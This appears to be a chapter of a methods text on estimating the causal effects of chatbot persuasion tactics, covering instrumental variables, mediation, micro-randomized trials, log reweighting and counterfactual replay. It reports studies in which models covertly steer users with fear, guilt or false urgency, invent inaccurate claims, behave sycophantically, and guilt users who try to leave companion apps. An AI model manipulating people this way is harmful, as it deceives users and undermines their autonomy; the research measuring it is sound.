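An experiment that randomly assigns a prompt measures the effect of the whole prompt, which can change several things at once, as the instruction to hide persuasion did in the bookshop. To attribute the effect to the tactic, researchers must either make an assumption about everything else the prompt changed or run another experiment that varies those things separately.

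### Dividing by the change in the tactic

Suppose a prompt that asks for guilt raises the share of conversations containing guilt from 10% to 70%, and raises uptake by 6 percentage points. In 10% of conversations the model would have used guilt anyway, and in 30% it doesn't use guilt even when told to. If the prompt works only through guilt, those conversations can't contribute to the difference, so all 6 points must come from the remaining 60%. In those conversations, the effect of guilt is

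6 / (0.70 − 0.10) = 10 percentage points.

This is the same division that corrected for incomplete adherence earlier, and statisticians call the method instrumental variables. The prompt is the instrument, something that changes the tactic and that the researchers control. Let Z be 1 if a user's model gets the prompt and 0 if not, T be 1 if guilt appears, and Y be 1 for uptake. The estimate is

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[T | Z = 1] − E[T | Z = 0]).

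Researchers can assign the prompt at random and check that it changes how often guilt appears. They also have to assume that the prompt never suppresses guilt in a conversation that would otherwise have contained it, which is usually plausible. The difficult assumption is that the prompt affects uptake only through guilt. Economists call this the exclusion restriction, and data from the two arms can't confirm it.

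If the prompt also makes the model write longer messages, and the extra length adds 3 points to uptake in every conversation, guilt accounts for only 3 of the 6 points. Its real effect is then 5 points, not the estimated 10. The error equals the prompt's side effect divided by the change in the tactic's frequency, so weak prompts are riskier. If a prompt raised the frequency of guilt by only 10 percentage points, the same side effect would inflate the estimate by 30 points.

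Labeling errors also distort the estimate. A labeler who misses a fifth of the conversations with guilt appeals will record 8% and 56% instead of 10% and 70%, which raises the estimate to 12.5 points. A yes-or-no label treats one guilt appeal the same as ten, so if the prompt adds appeals to conversations that already had one, the calculation ignores the effect of the added appeals on users.

Even a correct estimate applies only to the conversations that the prompt changed. The 10% in which the model uses guilt without being asked may involve the most reluctant users, on whom guilt could have a different effect. A company deciding whether to stop its model from using guilt needs to know the effect in those conversations, so it should test a prompt that removes guilt instead of one that adds it.

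### A request for facts that also brought errors

The information prompt in the 2025 UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues changed both the number of factual claims and their accuracy, which is a problem for using it as an instrument for the number alone. With the newer version of GPT-4o, it raised the count from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25, but lowered the share that were accurate from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5 showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling by 14 percentage points in one experiment and 10 in another.

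For the newer GPT-4o, a typical conversation therefore went from roughly 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims to 16 accurate and 9 inaccurate ones. Dividing the prompt's effect on attitudes by the 15 or so extra claims gives the effect of an accurate claim only if inaccurate claims are equally persuasive. Invented evidence might be more persuasive because the model can tailor it to the argument, or less persuasive if users notice that something is wrong.

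Researchers need at least two instruments to separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of their accuracy, and the instruments must change the two in different proportions. For example, researchers could randomize whether the model is prompted to make more claims and, independently, whether it has to check each claim before sending it.

### Three times as many manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues ran an experiment that could serve as an instrumental-variable test of manipulation, although they did not analyze it that way. They recruited 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of the participants read flip cards, and the rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of steering them toward one option. The prompt in one AI arm also told the model to use manipulative cues, such as fear,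 guilt or false urgency. The prompt in the other arm did not ask for such cues and told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies when prompted to and in 8.8% when not. Yet the two AI arms did not differ detectably in how often people changed their beliefs, agreed to sign a petition or gave up part of their bonus. In the investment task, more people's existing beliefs grew stronger in the more manipulative arm, and in the supplement task, more people in that arm reversed their preferences.

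These results support the conclusion that cue frequency doesn't consistently predict success, but they are weaker evidence that the cues have no effect, because the arm without the instruction also contained a good deal of manipulation. If cues appeared at random, a conversation of five replies, the minimum, had a 37% chance of containing at least one cue in that arm and an 84% chance in the arm with the instruction. Cues that changed the minds of 5% of the people who saw them would therefore produce a difference of only about 2 percentage points between the arms. If participants were split about evenly among the three countries, three topics and three arms, each arm had about 1,100 people per topic, and the margin of error was at least 4 points. Akbulut and colleagues measured cue frequency only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows how much it differed between the arms in the two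 tasks where the prompt made a difference.

Akbulut and colleagues also correlated individual cues with outcomes, without correcting for the number of tests. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behavior, while maligning other groups and sowing doubt about the user's surroundings were associated with more. These results only relate what the model happened to write to what users happened to do. The result for guilt matches the one from the charity conversations, but both could arise if the persuaders used guilt mainly on people who were resisting.

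### Sycophancy in nearly every conversation

Some tactics are so common that researchers can find almost no ordinary conversations without them to use as a comparison. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model either had no assigned position or had to maintain one of the two. The 616 participants included a control group that only recorded their own views.

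Afterward, another language model labeled 452 transcripts for sycophancy, defined as reinforcing the user's opinion without really challenging it. It labeled 98% of the conversations without an assigned position as sycophantic, and 87% of those in each of the other two arms. Sycophancy had no detectable association with opinion change (−0.05 on an 11-point scale, standard error 0.25).

The 95% interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.44, so it includes an effect as large as that of the whole conversation in the "too far" arm (0.38). Only about 40 conversations lacked sycophancy, and about three of those came from the arm without an assigned position. An even split between conversations with and without sycophancy would have reduced the standard error to about 0.15. The comparison still would not have been causal, because an argument between the user and the model may be the reason a conversation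 lacks sycophancy.

Frantzi and colleagues rightly describe this result as an association, but their abstract presents sycophancy as shaping users' experience. Users in sycophantic conversations did feel more aligned with the model and find it more persuasive. However, people who already agreed with the model, or who were easygoing, could have both drawn more agreement from it and enjoyed the conversation more.

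Comparing the randomized arms can't isolate the effect of sycophancy either. The rate of sycophancy differed by only 11 percentage points between arms, and the model's assigned position differed too. That position also affected how the model argued. It hedged in 89% of conversations when arguing that feminism has gone too far, compared with 56% to 66% in the other arms, and changed the subject about twice as often. To test sycophancy, researchers would have to keep the position fixed and randomly assign some users to a version of the model that openly disagrees with them.

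### Why randomizing a tactic doesn't randomize curiosity

Researchers often want to know why a tactic works. A mediator is something the tactic changes, such as curiosity, through which it may affect the outcome. The usual analysis fits two equations:

mediator = a × arm + error

outcome = c × arm + b × mediator + error.

The product a × b is the indirect effect, the part that supposedly works through the mediator, and c is the direct effect. Random assignment justifies treating a as causal, but not b, because chance decides who gets the tactic but not how curious they are.

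In a hypothetical experiment, half of the users are lonely. Lonely users are more curious about what the chatbot will say and also send it more messages, but curiosity has no effect on how many messages users send.

| Users | Arm | Curiosity (0–100) | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | Control | 70 | 3 |
| Not lonely | Control | 30 | 1 |
| Lonely | Tactic | 90 | 6 |
| Not lonely | Tactic | 50 | 4 |

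The tactic raises curiosity by 20 points and adds three messages. Within each arm, a difference of 40 points in curiosity goes with two extra messages, so b is 0.05. The estimated indirect effect is therefore 20 × 0.05 = 1 message, or a third of the tactic's effect, when curiosity's true share is zero. Adding users would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. Adjusting for loneliness would correct it, but researchers would have to know that loneliness mattered and measure it before the conversation.

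In the companion-app experiment, De Freitas and colleagues analyzed anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment as parallel mediators of the farewell messages' effect. Curiosity appeared to explain part of the effect that the fear-of-missing-out tactic had on how many messages and words users wrote and how long they stayed. Anger appeared to explain part of every tactic's effect on messages and words, but not on time, which is consistent with people writing a quick, irritated reply and leaving. The analysis detected no mediation by guilt or enjoyment.

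The timing of the questions weakens these results. Participants rated their feelings after the chat ended, by recalling how they felt just after the farewell message. Someone who stayed for six more messages could easily conclude that they must have been curious. Someone who argued with a chatbot that kept pleading may have been angry because of the argument. In both cases, the outcome would have influenced the supposed mediator.

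Putting all four feelings in one analysis also assumes that none of them affects another. A plea such as "I exist solely for you" may make people feel guilty and then annoyed at being made to feel guilty. Controlling for annoyance would hide the part of guilt's effect that comes through annoyance, so finding no indirect effect through guilt doesn't show that guilt was irrelevant.

Curiosity is still a likely explanation for the effect of fear of missing out. Comparing withholding the news with revealing it at once, as proposed earlier, would test this more directly. Researchers who can only measure a feeling should ask about it right after the farewell, before users can type again. They should also leave the question out for a random half of users to see whether asking it changes how long people stay.

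### Counting claims across arms

The number of claims a model makes is another possible mediator, and researchers can count it without relying on people's memories. In the 2025 UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across the eight persuasion prompts, those producing more claims also tended to change attitudes more (correlation 0.76, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion.

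They also ran a two-stage analysis across all their randomized conditions. They first used a machine-learning model to predict the average number of claims in each condition from features such as the language model, its training and the prompt, then regressed people's final attitudes on those predictions. The predicted number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and for 75% among models that had gone through their developers' own training. These percentages describe differences between conditions, which are much smaller than differences between people.

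The pattern was even stronger in the 2026 contest between AI and expert persuaders, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%. The fit was just as close among the human groups alone, but the two experiments in this analysis had only four classes of human persuader.

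When individual conversations are compared, a talkative user may draw more claims out of the model and also be easier to persuade. Comparing whole conditions avoids this problem because random assignment spreads talkative users evenly across them. But the conditions may still differ in more than the number of claims. A debater who makes more claims than an ordinary person probably also chooses better ones, and a stronger model may write more clearly.

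In the UK study, the effect per claim depended on how the number of claims was changed, which suggests that the number of claims was not all that mattered. For some open models, Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model choose the most persuasive-looking of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. This added only 1.15 claims per conversation but increased persuasion by 2.32 points, or about 2 points per claim, nearly seven times the 0.30 points per claim from the prompts. At the prompts' rate, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points.

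Diminishing returns may account for some of the gap, since an extra claim probably matters more in a conversation that has few. But the gap is also what we would expect if the second model picked replies that were more persuasive in several ways, only one of which was the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this method as further evidence for the importance of claims. It fits their account, but it also suggests that other features of the replies mattered a great deal.

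In the 2026 contest, the difference between AI and human persuaders disappeared once the analysis adjusted for the number of claims. The remaining difference was within about 3 points of zero. This mediation analysis has the same weakness as the one about curiosity. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell why claims predict persuasion. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits the user, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

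Direct manipulation gives stronger evidence because the experimenter decides how many claims a user sees. The arm that held the AI to human speed and length came closer to this, but it also changed message length and delay. A cleaner experiment would have the model draft 12 claims and let software randomly choose whether to show 4, 8 or all 12. Selecting the claims at random would keep their average accuracy and quality the same. With fewer claims, either the message gets shorter or the explanation of each claim gets longer, so the researchers would still have to choose which length to hold constant.

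### A referee's objection to the voter study

The peer review of a study in *Nature* shows how hard it can be to move from correlating a tactic with persuasion to manipulating the tactic experimentally. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election. In the submitted version, they rated the conversations on 27 persuasion strategies and reported that polite, factual and personalized ones were more persuasive.

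One referee objected that observing which strategy the AI used gave only correlational evidence. Two others, in a joint review, pointed out that the prompts had told the models to be respectful and fact-based, and asked whether the analysis showed anything more than models following their instructions.

Lin and colleagues responded with new experiments on elections in Canada and Poland, in which they prohibited a strategy in some arms. Prohibiting facts and evidence reduced persuasion in both countries. Prohibiting personalization, which they tested only in Poland, made no significant difference. Responding to a person's own arguments had strongly predicted persuasion in the American data, but personalization wasn't strongly correlated with persuasion in Canada or Poland. The American correlation may have been misleading, or personalization may matter more in an American presidential election.

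In a further Polish arm, the researchers removed all advice on how to persuade. The model used much the same strategies, apart from telling fewer stories, and was about as persuasive. This suggests that its factual style was largely a default rather than a result of the detailed instructions. But changing the prompt can't show whether a strategy works if the model still uses that strategy almost as much as before.

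A referee noticed that the prompt prohibiting facts also prohibited rationality, critical thinking and reason-based persuasion, and called it "extremely lobotomizing." The model also largely replaced evidence with storytelling. The experiments are good evidence that removing facts and reasoning together makes a chatbot less persuasive. Lin and colleagues attribute the loss to the lack of facts and evidence, but the experiments don't show how much of it comes from removing the facts. An arm that allowed general reasoning but no specific facts would help separate the two effects.

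### Features of a text as treatments

Changing even a single sentence can affect users in more than one way, because people infer things that the text doesn't state. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied experiments that describe an imaginary country and vary whether it is a democracy. Calling it a democracy also changes where respondents think it is, so any effect on their willingness to go to war could come from its supposed location instead of its government. Dafoe and colleagues relate this problem to the exclusion restriction.

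A guilt appeal can also change what users believe about the charity. If a chatbot pleads for hungry children, users may infer that the charity itself runs the chatbot or is short of money. Whether this is a problem depends on the research question. A regulator may want to measure the full effect of the message, including these inferences, while a psychologist studying guilt wants to exclude them.

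Researchers can test whether a tactic changes users' background beliefs by asking about a fact the tactic cannot change, which serves as a negative control outcome. A guilt appeal can't change the year a charity was founded, so if users in the guilt arm guess a different year than users in the other arm, the appeal has changed their beliefs about the charity. Dafoe and colleagues found that stating background details made people's beliefs more similar across arms, but mainly about those details and closely related ones. In a chatbot experiment, researchers could tell users in both arms who runs the chatbot and how the charity is funded.

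Other methods deal with features of the text itself. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer (2023) define a "latent treatment" as a feature that researchers have to read a text to identify, such as an attack on an opponent in a political advertisement. They show that randomly assigning texts to readers isn't enough to isolate the effect of such a feature, because other features of the text may vary with it.

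Suppose that 80% of guilt messages and 20% of control messages end with a question. As in the earlier farewell example, guilt adds 0.1 replies and a question adds 0.6. The simple difference between the two groups of messages is then

0.1 + 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.46 replies,

more than four times the effect of guilt. Labeling the questions as well and comparing messages that are alike in this respect would recover the 0.1. That requires some guilt messages without questions and some control messages with them, so having many versions of the text helps. It also requires the researchers to think of every important feature that accompanies guilt.

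*Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora* (Fong and Grimmer, 2016) presents an earlier method for finding text features that seem to influence readers. It uses one set of texts and readers to find the features and another to estimate their effects, so that a chance pattern in the first set isn't mistaken for an effect. When the method was applied to biographies of political candidates, it found that readers rated candidates higher for military service and lower for being a lawyer. The same method could identify which features of a chatbot's messages are worth testing in a proper experiment.

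In *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) try to adjust for features that nobody has labeled. An open model such as Llama 3 writes the texts, and the researchers save the internal representation from which it produced them. That representation contains the information in the text, including its tone and topic. Adjusting for all of it would also control for the guilt whose effect they want to measure, so the method learns a smaller summary of the other features that affect the outcome. This works only if guilt can vary while those features stay the same. If every guilt message also includes a plea for a reply, no statistical method can separate the two effects.

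These methods are most useful for an opening message or a fixed farewell, where researchers can randomize which text each user reads. Later in a live conversation, the user's reluctance again confounds the comparison, and adjusting for every feature of the model's message would not remove that confounding.

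## Measuring a tactic's effect turn by turn

An experiment that assigns whole conversations to guilt or no guilt can't show when guilt works. Suppose uptake is 3 percentage points higher in the guilt arm. Guilt may have helped a little at every refusal, or won over many users at the first refusal and driven others away at the third. Sorting the conversations by when guilt appeared won't distinguish these cases, because only stubborn users reach a third refusal.

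Conversations within one arm can also differ widely. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are both randomly assigned a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms it down, while the troll trades insults with it, so how much rudeness each of them meets depends on their own behavior, even though the chatbot was assigned at random. Fresh and Shin suggest randomizing closer to the message of interest, by choosing the model's next message at random at selected points in the conversation.

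### A coin flip at every refusal

Health researchers developed a design like this for phone apps. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk. At five set times a day, the app randomizes whether to send a suggestion such as taking a walk, which gives 210 randomizations per person over six weeks. The same design could test the effect of guilt appeals by a chatbot that asks people to sign a petition.

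| | HeartSteps | Petition chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Decision point | Five set times a day | Each time the user refuses |
| Who is eligible | People who aren't driving, already walking or snoozing the app | Users who have refused but haven't asked to stop and don't seem distressed |
| Known probability | 40% chance of a suggestion | 50% chance of a guilt appeal |
| Outcome soon afterward | Steps in the next 60 minutes | Whether the user agrees in the next message |

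Software outside the model should check whether the user's latest message is a refusal and, if it is, flip a coin to decide whether to tell the model to use guilt in its reply or avoid it. The check has to come before the flip so that the result can't influence which messages count as refusals. When the latest message isn't a refusal, the model should avoid guilt. The analysis compares replies by how the coin landed, even when the model didn't follow the instruction, for the same reason that a trial that randomizes whole conversations analyzes everyone in their assigned arm.

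Eligibility changes as the conversation goes on. Klasnja and colleagues point out that people HeartSteps helps may already be walking when the next suggestion is due, while people it annoys may snooze it. In the chatbot, users who agree or leave never refuse again. The effect at the third refusal therefore applies only to users who are still there and still refusing, the group a designer needs to know about when deciding what the model should do at that point.

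The health trials need few people because they randomize each person many times. By one calculation, HeartSteps could detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations with 43 participants, even if they were available only half the time. With 210 decision points each, they would still provide about 4,500 usable randomizations. If a typical chat contains two refusals, matching that would take more than 2,000 users, so repeated randomization reduces the number of people needed far less in a short conversation than in a six-week program.

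### The proximal effect and its weights

The proximal effect is the effect of using the tactic at one turn on what the user does soon afterward. Let Aₜ be 1 if the coin calls for guilt at turn t and 0 if not, Yₜ₊₁ be 1 if the user then agrees, and Hₜ be everything that happened before the flip. Let Iₜ be 1 if the user is eligible. In Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, the effect is, in its simplest form,

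E[ E(Yₜ₊₁ | Aₜ = 1, Iₜ = 1, Hₜ) − E(Yₜ₊₁ | Aₜ = 0, Iₜ = 1, Hₜ) | Iₜ = 1 ].

The inner difference compares guilt with no guilt after the same history, and the outer average is taken over the histories of all eligible users. Researchers can also average separately over different kinds of refusals, such as polite and angry ones, to learn which kind guilt works better after.

If the coin is always fair, the simple difference in acceptance rates estimates this effect. But researchers may prefer to weight the coin to spare people who refuse firmly. Suppose they use guilt after 60% of hesitant refusals and 20% of firm ones, with 500 refusals of each kind, and guilt raises acceptance by 10 percentage points in both groups.

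| Refusal | Accept with guilt | Accept without guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 120 of 300 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Firm | 15 of 100 (15%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| All | 135 of 400 (34%) | 80 of 600 (13%) |

The difference in the bottom row is about 20 points, twice the real effect, because most guilt appeals went to hesitant users. Weighting the replies corrects this. Suppose p is the probability of guilt that the software used at that moment, and q is a fixed number such as the overall share of refusals that got guilt, here 40%. Each reply with guilt gets the weight q/p, and each reply without it gets (1 − q)/(1 − p). A guilt appeal counts 0.4/0.2 = 2 times after a firm refusal and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 times after a hesitant one. The weighted acceptance rates are 27.5% with guilt and 17.5% without it, which gives the real effect of 10 points.

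Boruvka and colleagues apply these weights in a regression:

Yₜ₊₁ = baseline prediction from Hₜ + β(Aₜ − q) + error.

Here β is the proximal effect. Because the regression subtracts q from Aₜ, a poor baseline prediction makes β less precise but doesn't bias it in large samples. In simulations with a true effect of −0.2, this method's estimates averaged −0.20, and its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Estimates from an ordinary regression for repeated measurements averaged as little as −0.10, with intervals that contained the true value only 78% of the time. That regression was biased because it omitted a factor that changed both the treatment's effect and the chance of treatment.

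As in a trial of whole conversations, the baseline prediction may include the user's mood before the flip, but not after it. The standard errors must also allow for several refusals by the same person. Boruvka and colleagues developed their method for continuous outcomes, and *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) covers outcomes with only two values, such as accepting or refusing.

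### Why 10 points and 2 points make 9.6

Suppose that 1,000 users refuse to sign. The software flips a fair coin for each, and 500 get a guilt appeal. Of these, 150 accept, compared with 100 of the 500 who don't get the appeal, so the proximal effect at the first refusal is 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points. The other 750 users refuse again, and the software flips a new coin for each. This time 20% accept with the guilt appeal and 18% without it, so the proximal effect is 2 percentage points.

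It is tempting to add the two and conclude that a model that always uses guilt would get 12 points more uptake than one that never does. But the second request reaches only people who refused the first one:

always guilt: 30% + 70% × 20% = 44%

never guilt: 20% + 80% × 18% = 34.4%.

The difference is 9.6 points. At the first refusal, guilt raises acceptance by ten people per hundred, but 18% of those ten (1.8 people) would have accepted a plain second request anyway, which leaves a gain of 8.2 points. At the second refusal, guilt adds 2 points among the 70% who are still refusing, or 1.4 points overall.

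With this many users, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points for the first proximal effect and nearly 6 for the second. The experiment provides good evidence that guilt works at the first refusal, but the 2-point effect at the second could easily be due to chance. The drop from 10 to 2 only just exceeds its margin of nearly 8 points, so testing even a simple claim about timing requires a fairly large experiment.

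### When the first appeal changes the second

The calculation assumes that acceptance rates at the second refusal don't depend on whether the user received a guilt appeal at the first. Carryover, a lasting effect of earlier uses of the tactic, would violate this assumption. Klasnja and colleagues give the example of someone who ignores a suggestion to walk to a salad bar but remembers it and goes the next day. A guilt appeal could likewise persuade the user later, or it could irritate them and make the next appeal less effective.

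Suppose a second guilt appeal persuades 10% of users who have already had one, while a first appeal at the same point persuades about 29%. When a fair coin decides whether to use guilt, these rates average to the 20% in the example. Always using guilt would then produce 37% uptake (30% + 70% × 10%), only 2.6 points more than never using it.

Carryover also makes the proximal effect depend on how often the experiment uses the tactic. If the software had used guilt after 90% of first refusals, most people at the second refusal would already have had one appeal. Guilt would then win over about 12% of them, compared with 18% without it, so the proximal effect would be −6 points instead of 2. Both numbers are correct for their own experiment, so Boruvka and colleagues recommend always reporting how often people received the treatment along with the estimated effect.

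Later acceptance rates can differ even if nobody remembers the first appeal. In the example, guilt persuades 50 more people than the plain request does at the first refusal, and these may be the easiest to persuade of those who would otherwise have refused. If 20 of them would have accepted a plain second request, the remaining group is harder to persuade, and acceptance of that request falls from 18% (72 of 400) to about 15% (52 of 350).

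The assumption isn't necessary. Two coin flips create four sequences, so researchers can estimate the acceptance rate after two guilt appeals from only the users who got two. Combining the first-refusal rates with second-refusal rates calculated separately for each sequence estimates the 9.6-point difference with a margin of error of about 7.3 points. Pooling the second-refusal data, as the assumption allows, narrows the margin only to about 6 points, which hardly seems worth the risk of the assumption being wrong. Assigning 500 users to guilt throughout and 500 to no guilt also gives a margin of about 6 points, without any assumption about carryover. A company that only wants to know whether to ban guilt should run that simpler experiment, since flipping a coin at each refusal is for finding out when guilt works.

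Researchers can also measure carryover directly by estimating how one coin flip affects what the user does several turns later, which Boruvka and colleagues call a lagged effect. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to long-term outcomes, which for a chatbot could mean whether the user still supports the petition a month later.

### Trials that randomize messages again and again

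Several trials of automated coaching and messaging have randomized each person many times. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) randomly chose one of five methods to produce each day's message in a 30-day study. Some methods used a language model, and others used random choice or a learning algorithm. The study compares methods of producing messages, so a difference between them would not show which tactic was responsible.

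*Personalizing digital mental health* describes a 60-day trial that is more closely related to tactics. Each day, software randomly chose to send either no message or one of six kinds, such as messages to help participants tolerate distress or think more helpful thoughts. Participants rated their mood three hours later. Because one option was no message, the trial can measure the effect of each kind of message as well as compare the kinds with each other.

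In *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies*, smokers talked with a text-based coach called Mel in up to five sessions. Mel asked about their beliefs, time and energy, and then proposed a randomly chosen activity. About two days later, Mel asked how much effort they had put into the activity. This design is close to what a trial of conversational tactics needs, because Mel recorded the user's state before each random choice and the response afterward.

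All three trials leave at least several hours between random choices. A chatbot may make its second random choice a minute after the first, while the user is still annoyed or moved by the previous message, so carryover is probably a bigger problem for chatbots. Carryover can also matter over longer gaps. *Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman, 2022) tested whether software that chooses persuasive messages should consider the state a message will leave the user in, as well as the user's state beforehand.

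### Logs in which nobody flipped a coin

Companies have far more ordinary chat logs than experimental data. In those logs, the model chose its tactics in response to the user, so an analyst might adjust for the user's latest mood. This adjustment is enough to estimate the proximal effect if mood is the only thing that influences both the model's choice and the user's decision, but it fails for the effect of using the tactic repeatedly, because earlier uses may have changed the user's mood.

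In a hypothetical set of 2,000 conversations, the model uses guilt at the first turn in half of them, regardless of the user. This raises the share of users who are irritated at the second turn from 20% to 60%. At the second turn, the model uses guilt with 80% of irritated users and 20% of calm ones. Without guilt at that turn, 50% of calm users and 20% of irritated users eventually agree. Using guilt at that turn raises both rates by 5 percentage points.

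The table shows the conversations with guilt at both turns or neither.

| Conversations | Number | Agree | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt twice, irritated | 480 | 120 | 1.25 | 600 | 150 |
| Guilt twice, calm | 80 | 44 | 5 | 400 | 220 |
| No guilt, irritated | 40 | 8 | 5 | 200 | 40 |
| No guilt, calm | 640 | 320 | 1.25 | 800 | 400 |

Using guilt twice lowers uptake by 7 points. The first appeal irritates 40 more users in every hundred, and irritation lowers uptake by 30 points, so the first appeal lowers uptake by 12 points overall. The second raises it by 5. Without any adjustment, the drop appears to be 19 points, since 29% of users agree after two guilt appeals and 48% after none. Comparing irritated users only with each other, and calm users likewise, makes guilt appear to raise uptake by 5 points in both groups. This adjustment hides the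 12-point loss because it treats the irritation as if it had been there from the start.

A marginal structural model, a method that James Robins introduced in the 1990s, reweights the data instead. Each conversation gets the weight

1 / [P(A₁ | H₁) × P(A₂ | H₂)],

where each P is the probability of what the model actually did at that turn, given the history. Unusual choices count for more. The model uses guilt with only 20% of calm users at the second turn, so each of those conversations has to stand for five. (The table leaves out the first turn's factor of 2, which is the same for everyone.) In the weighted data, the model's second choice no longer depends on the user's mood, but the first appeal's effect on mood remains. Uptake is 370 of 1,000 with guilt twice and 440 of 1,000 without it, which gives the correct −7 points.

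The structural model itself is an equation for the average outcome of each sequence:

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = 44% − 12a₁ + 5a₂,

with the effects in percentage points. Here a₁ and a₂ are 1 for guilt at that turn and 0 otherwise. An equation like this becomes useful in longer conversations, where any one sequence is rare. If the model uses guilt half the time, a particular sequence of ten choices has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a handful of conversations could determine the result. Analysts can instead model the outcome as a function of, say, the number of appeals, at the cost of assuming that their order doesn't matter.

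When analysts don't know the probabilities, they have to estimate them. Boruvka and colleagues did this with BASICS-Mobile, an app that sent college students either mindfulness messages or general health information to reduce smoking and drinking. The app assigned messages by a complicated rule, without randomization, so the researchers estimated the probability of a mindfulness message from people's recent smoking, their reported urge to smoke and whether they had just started the program. Mindfulness messages appeared to reduce smoking by between 0.15 and 5.45 cigarettes a day, but only when people had not reported a growing need to control their thoughts. The study had only 28 participants and the actual rule also used other information, so the analysis is best treated as an illustration, which is how Boruvka and colleagues present it.

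### What a chatbot's log has to contain

Fresh and Shin doubt that adjusting for the recorded conversation removes all confounding, because users' beliefs and engagement can influence both later messages and the outcome. This is a serious concern with human persuaders, who act on impressions that the log doesn't record. But a language model's only information about the user comes from its input. If the log contains that whole input, the user's hidden traits can affect which tactic the model uses only through recorded text.

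The log needs the exact input at every turn, including the system prompt, any memory of earlier chats and any documents the model looked up. It should also record the model version, the sampling settings, whether the user was eligible, which tactic appeared and what the user eventually did, and it should include users who left. The analysis should use the model's own probability of choosing the tactic rather than reduce all this to a mood score, which would bring the confounding back if the model had responded to something else in the text.

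A company can't simply read off that probability. Language models write in small pieces of text called tokens and give each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the chance of one exact message. If a reply has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, that chance is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, even if the model uses guilt 60% of the time at that point. The probability of the tactic is the sum over every message that contains it:

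P(guilt | H) = sum of P(m | H) over all messages m that use guilt.

Nobody can list all those messages, but a company can estimate the sum by having the same model generate many replies to the same input and labeling them. If 120 of 200 replies use guilt, the probability is about 60%, with a margin of error of 7 points. If none do, the true figure is probably below 1.5%, and the logs contain almost no evidence about what guilt would have done there. Weighting can't supply that evidence, so an experiment would have to. Correct weights also don't solve the problem of bundled changes, because messages with guilt may differ from the others in length or warmth.

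### Counselors who shared a shift

Logs of human conversations don't include such probabilities, but the way an organization assigns its staff can provide some randomness. At Crisis Text Line, counselors choose their shifts, and the platform then assigns each texter to a counselor more or less at random. Zhang and colleagues used this assignment process to study 4,861 counselors who had each handled at least 80 conversations.

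They estimated how outcomes would change if the platform assigned a conversation to a counselor with one habit rather than another. They compared counselors only within shifts, and they measured each counselor's habits and outcomes in separate conversations. That way, if a counselor sounds cheerful because a texter is easy to help, that texter's good rating isn't counted as an effect of the cheerfulness.

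Many associations shrank. Counselors with longer conversations had seemed much better at closing them properly, but this link largely disappeared with the separate sets of conversations and was not significant in the comparison within shifts. Counselors who wrote longer messages or echoed the texter's words more still tended to get better ratings.

Zhang and colleagues then simulated giving all of a shift's conversations to the counselors whose habits predicted the best results. With the top quarter of counselors, ratings improved in 74% of shifts, but the share of conversations that closed properly didn't improve significantly. Only 29% of conversations received a rating, so the gain applies to texters who answered the survey. Assignment also wasn't perfectly random, because the platform gave priority to clear cases of suicidal thinking and experienced counselors could handle several conversations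 at once.

These results concern choosing counselors, which is different from changing what a counselor says. Zhang and colleagues warn that telling all counselors to write longer messages might have no effect, because length may only be a sign of something else, such as eloquence. An AI company that randomly assigns users to different versions of its model could use the same method to learn which version does better, but not whether guilt caused the difference.

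## Replaying a conversation with one message changed

A log contains only one continuation of each conversation. If the model answered a user's refusal with a guilt appeal, the log doesn't show what the user would have done after a plain reply. Weighting can estimate this from similar conversations, but only if the model sometimes gave plain replies to such refusals. Counterfactual replay creates the missing continuation by changing one message in the recorded conversation and continuing from there.

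### From one recorded turn to two branches

Suppose a chatbot asks for a donation, the user writes "Not today, sorry", and the chatbot replies that a child will go hungry as a result. Researchers can replay this turn in five steps.

1. Choose the turn by a rule written before anyone looks at how the conversations ended.
2. Freeze everything before the chatbot's reply, including the system prompt and any stored information about the user.
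3. Produce a version of the reply without the guilt appeal.
4. Continue the conversation many times from the original reply and equally often from the new one.
5. Compare how often the two branches end in a donation.

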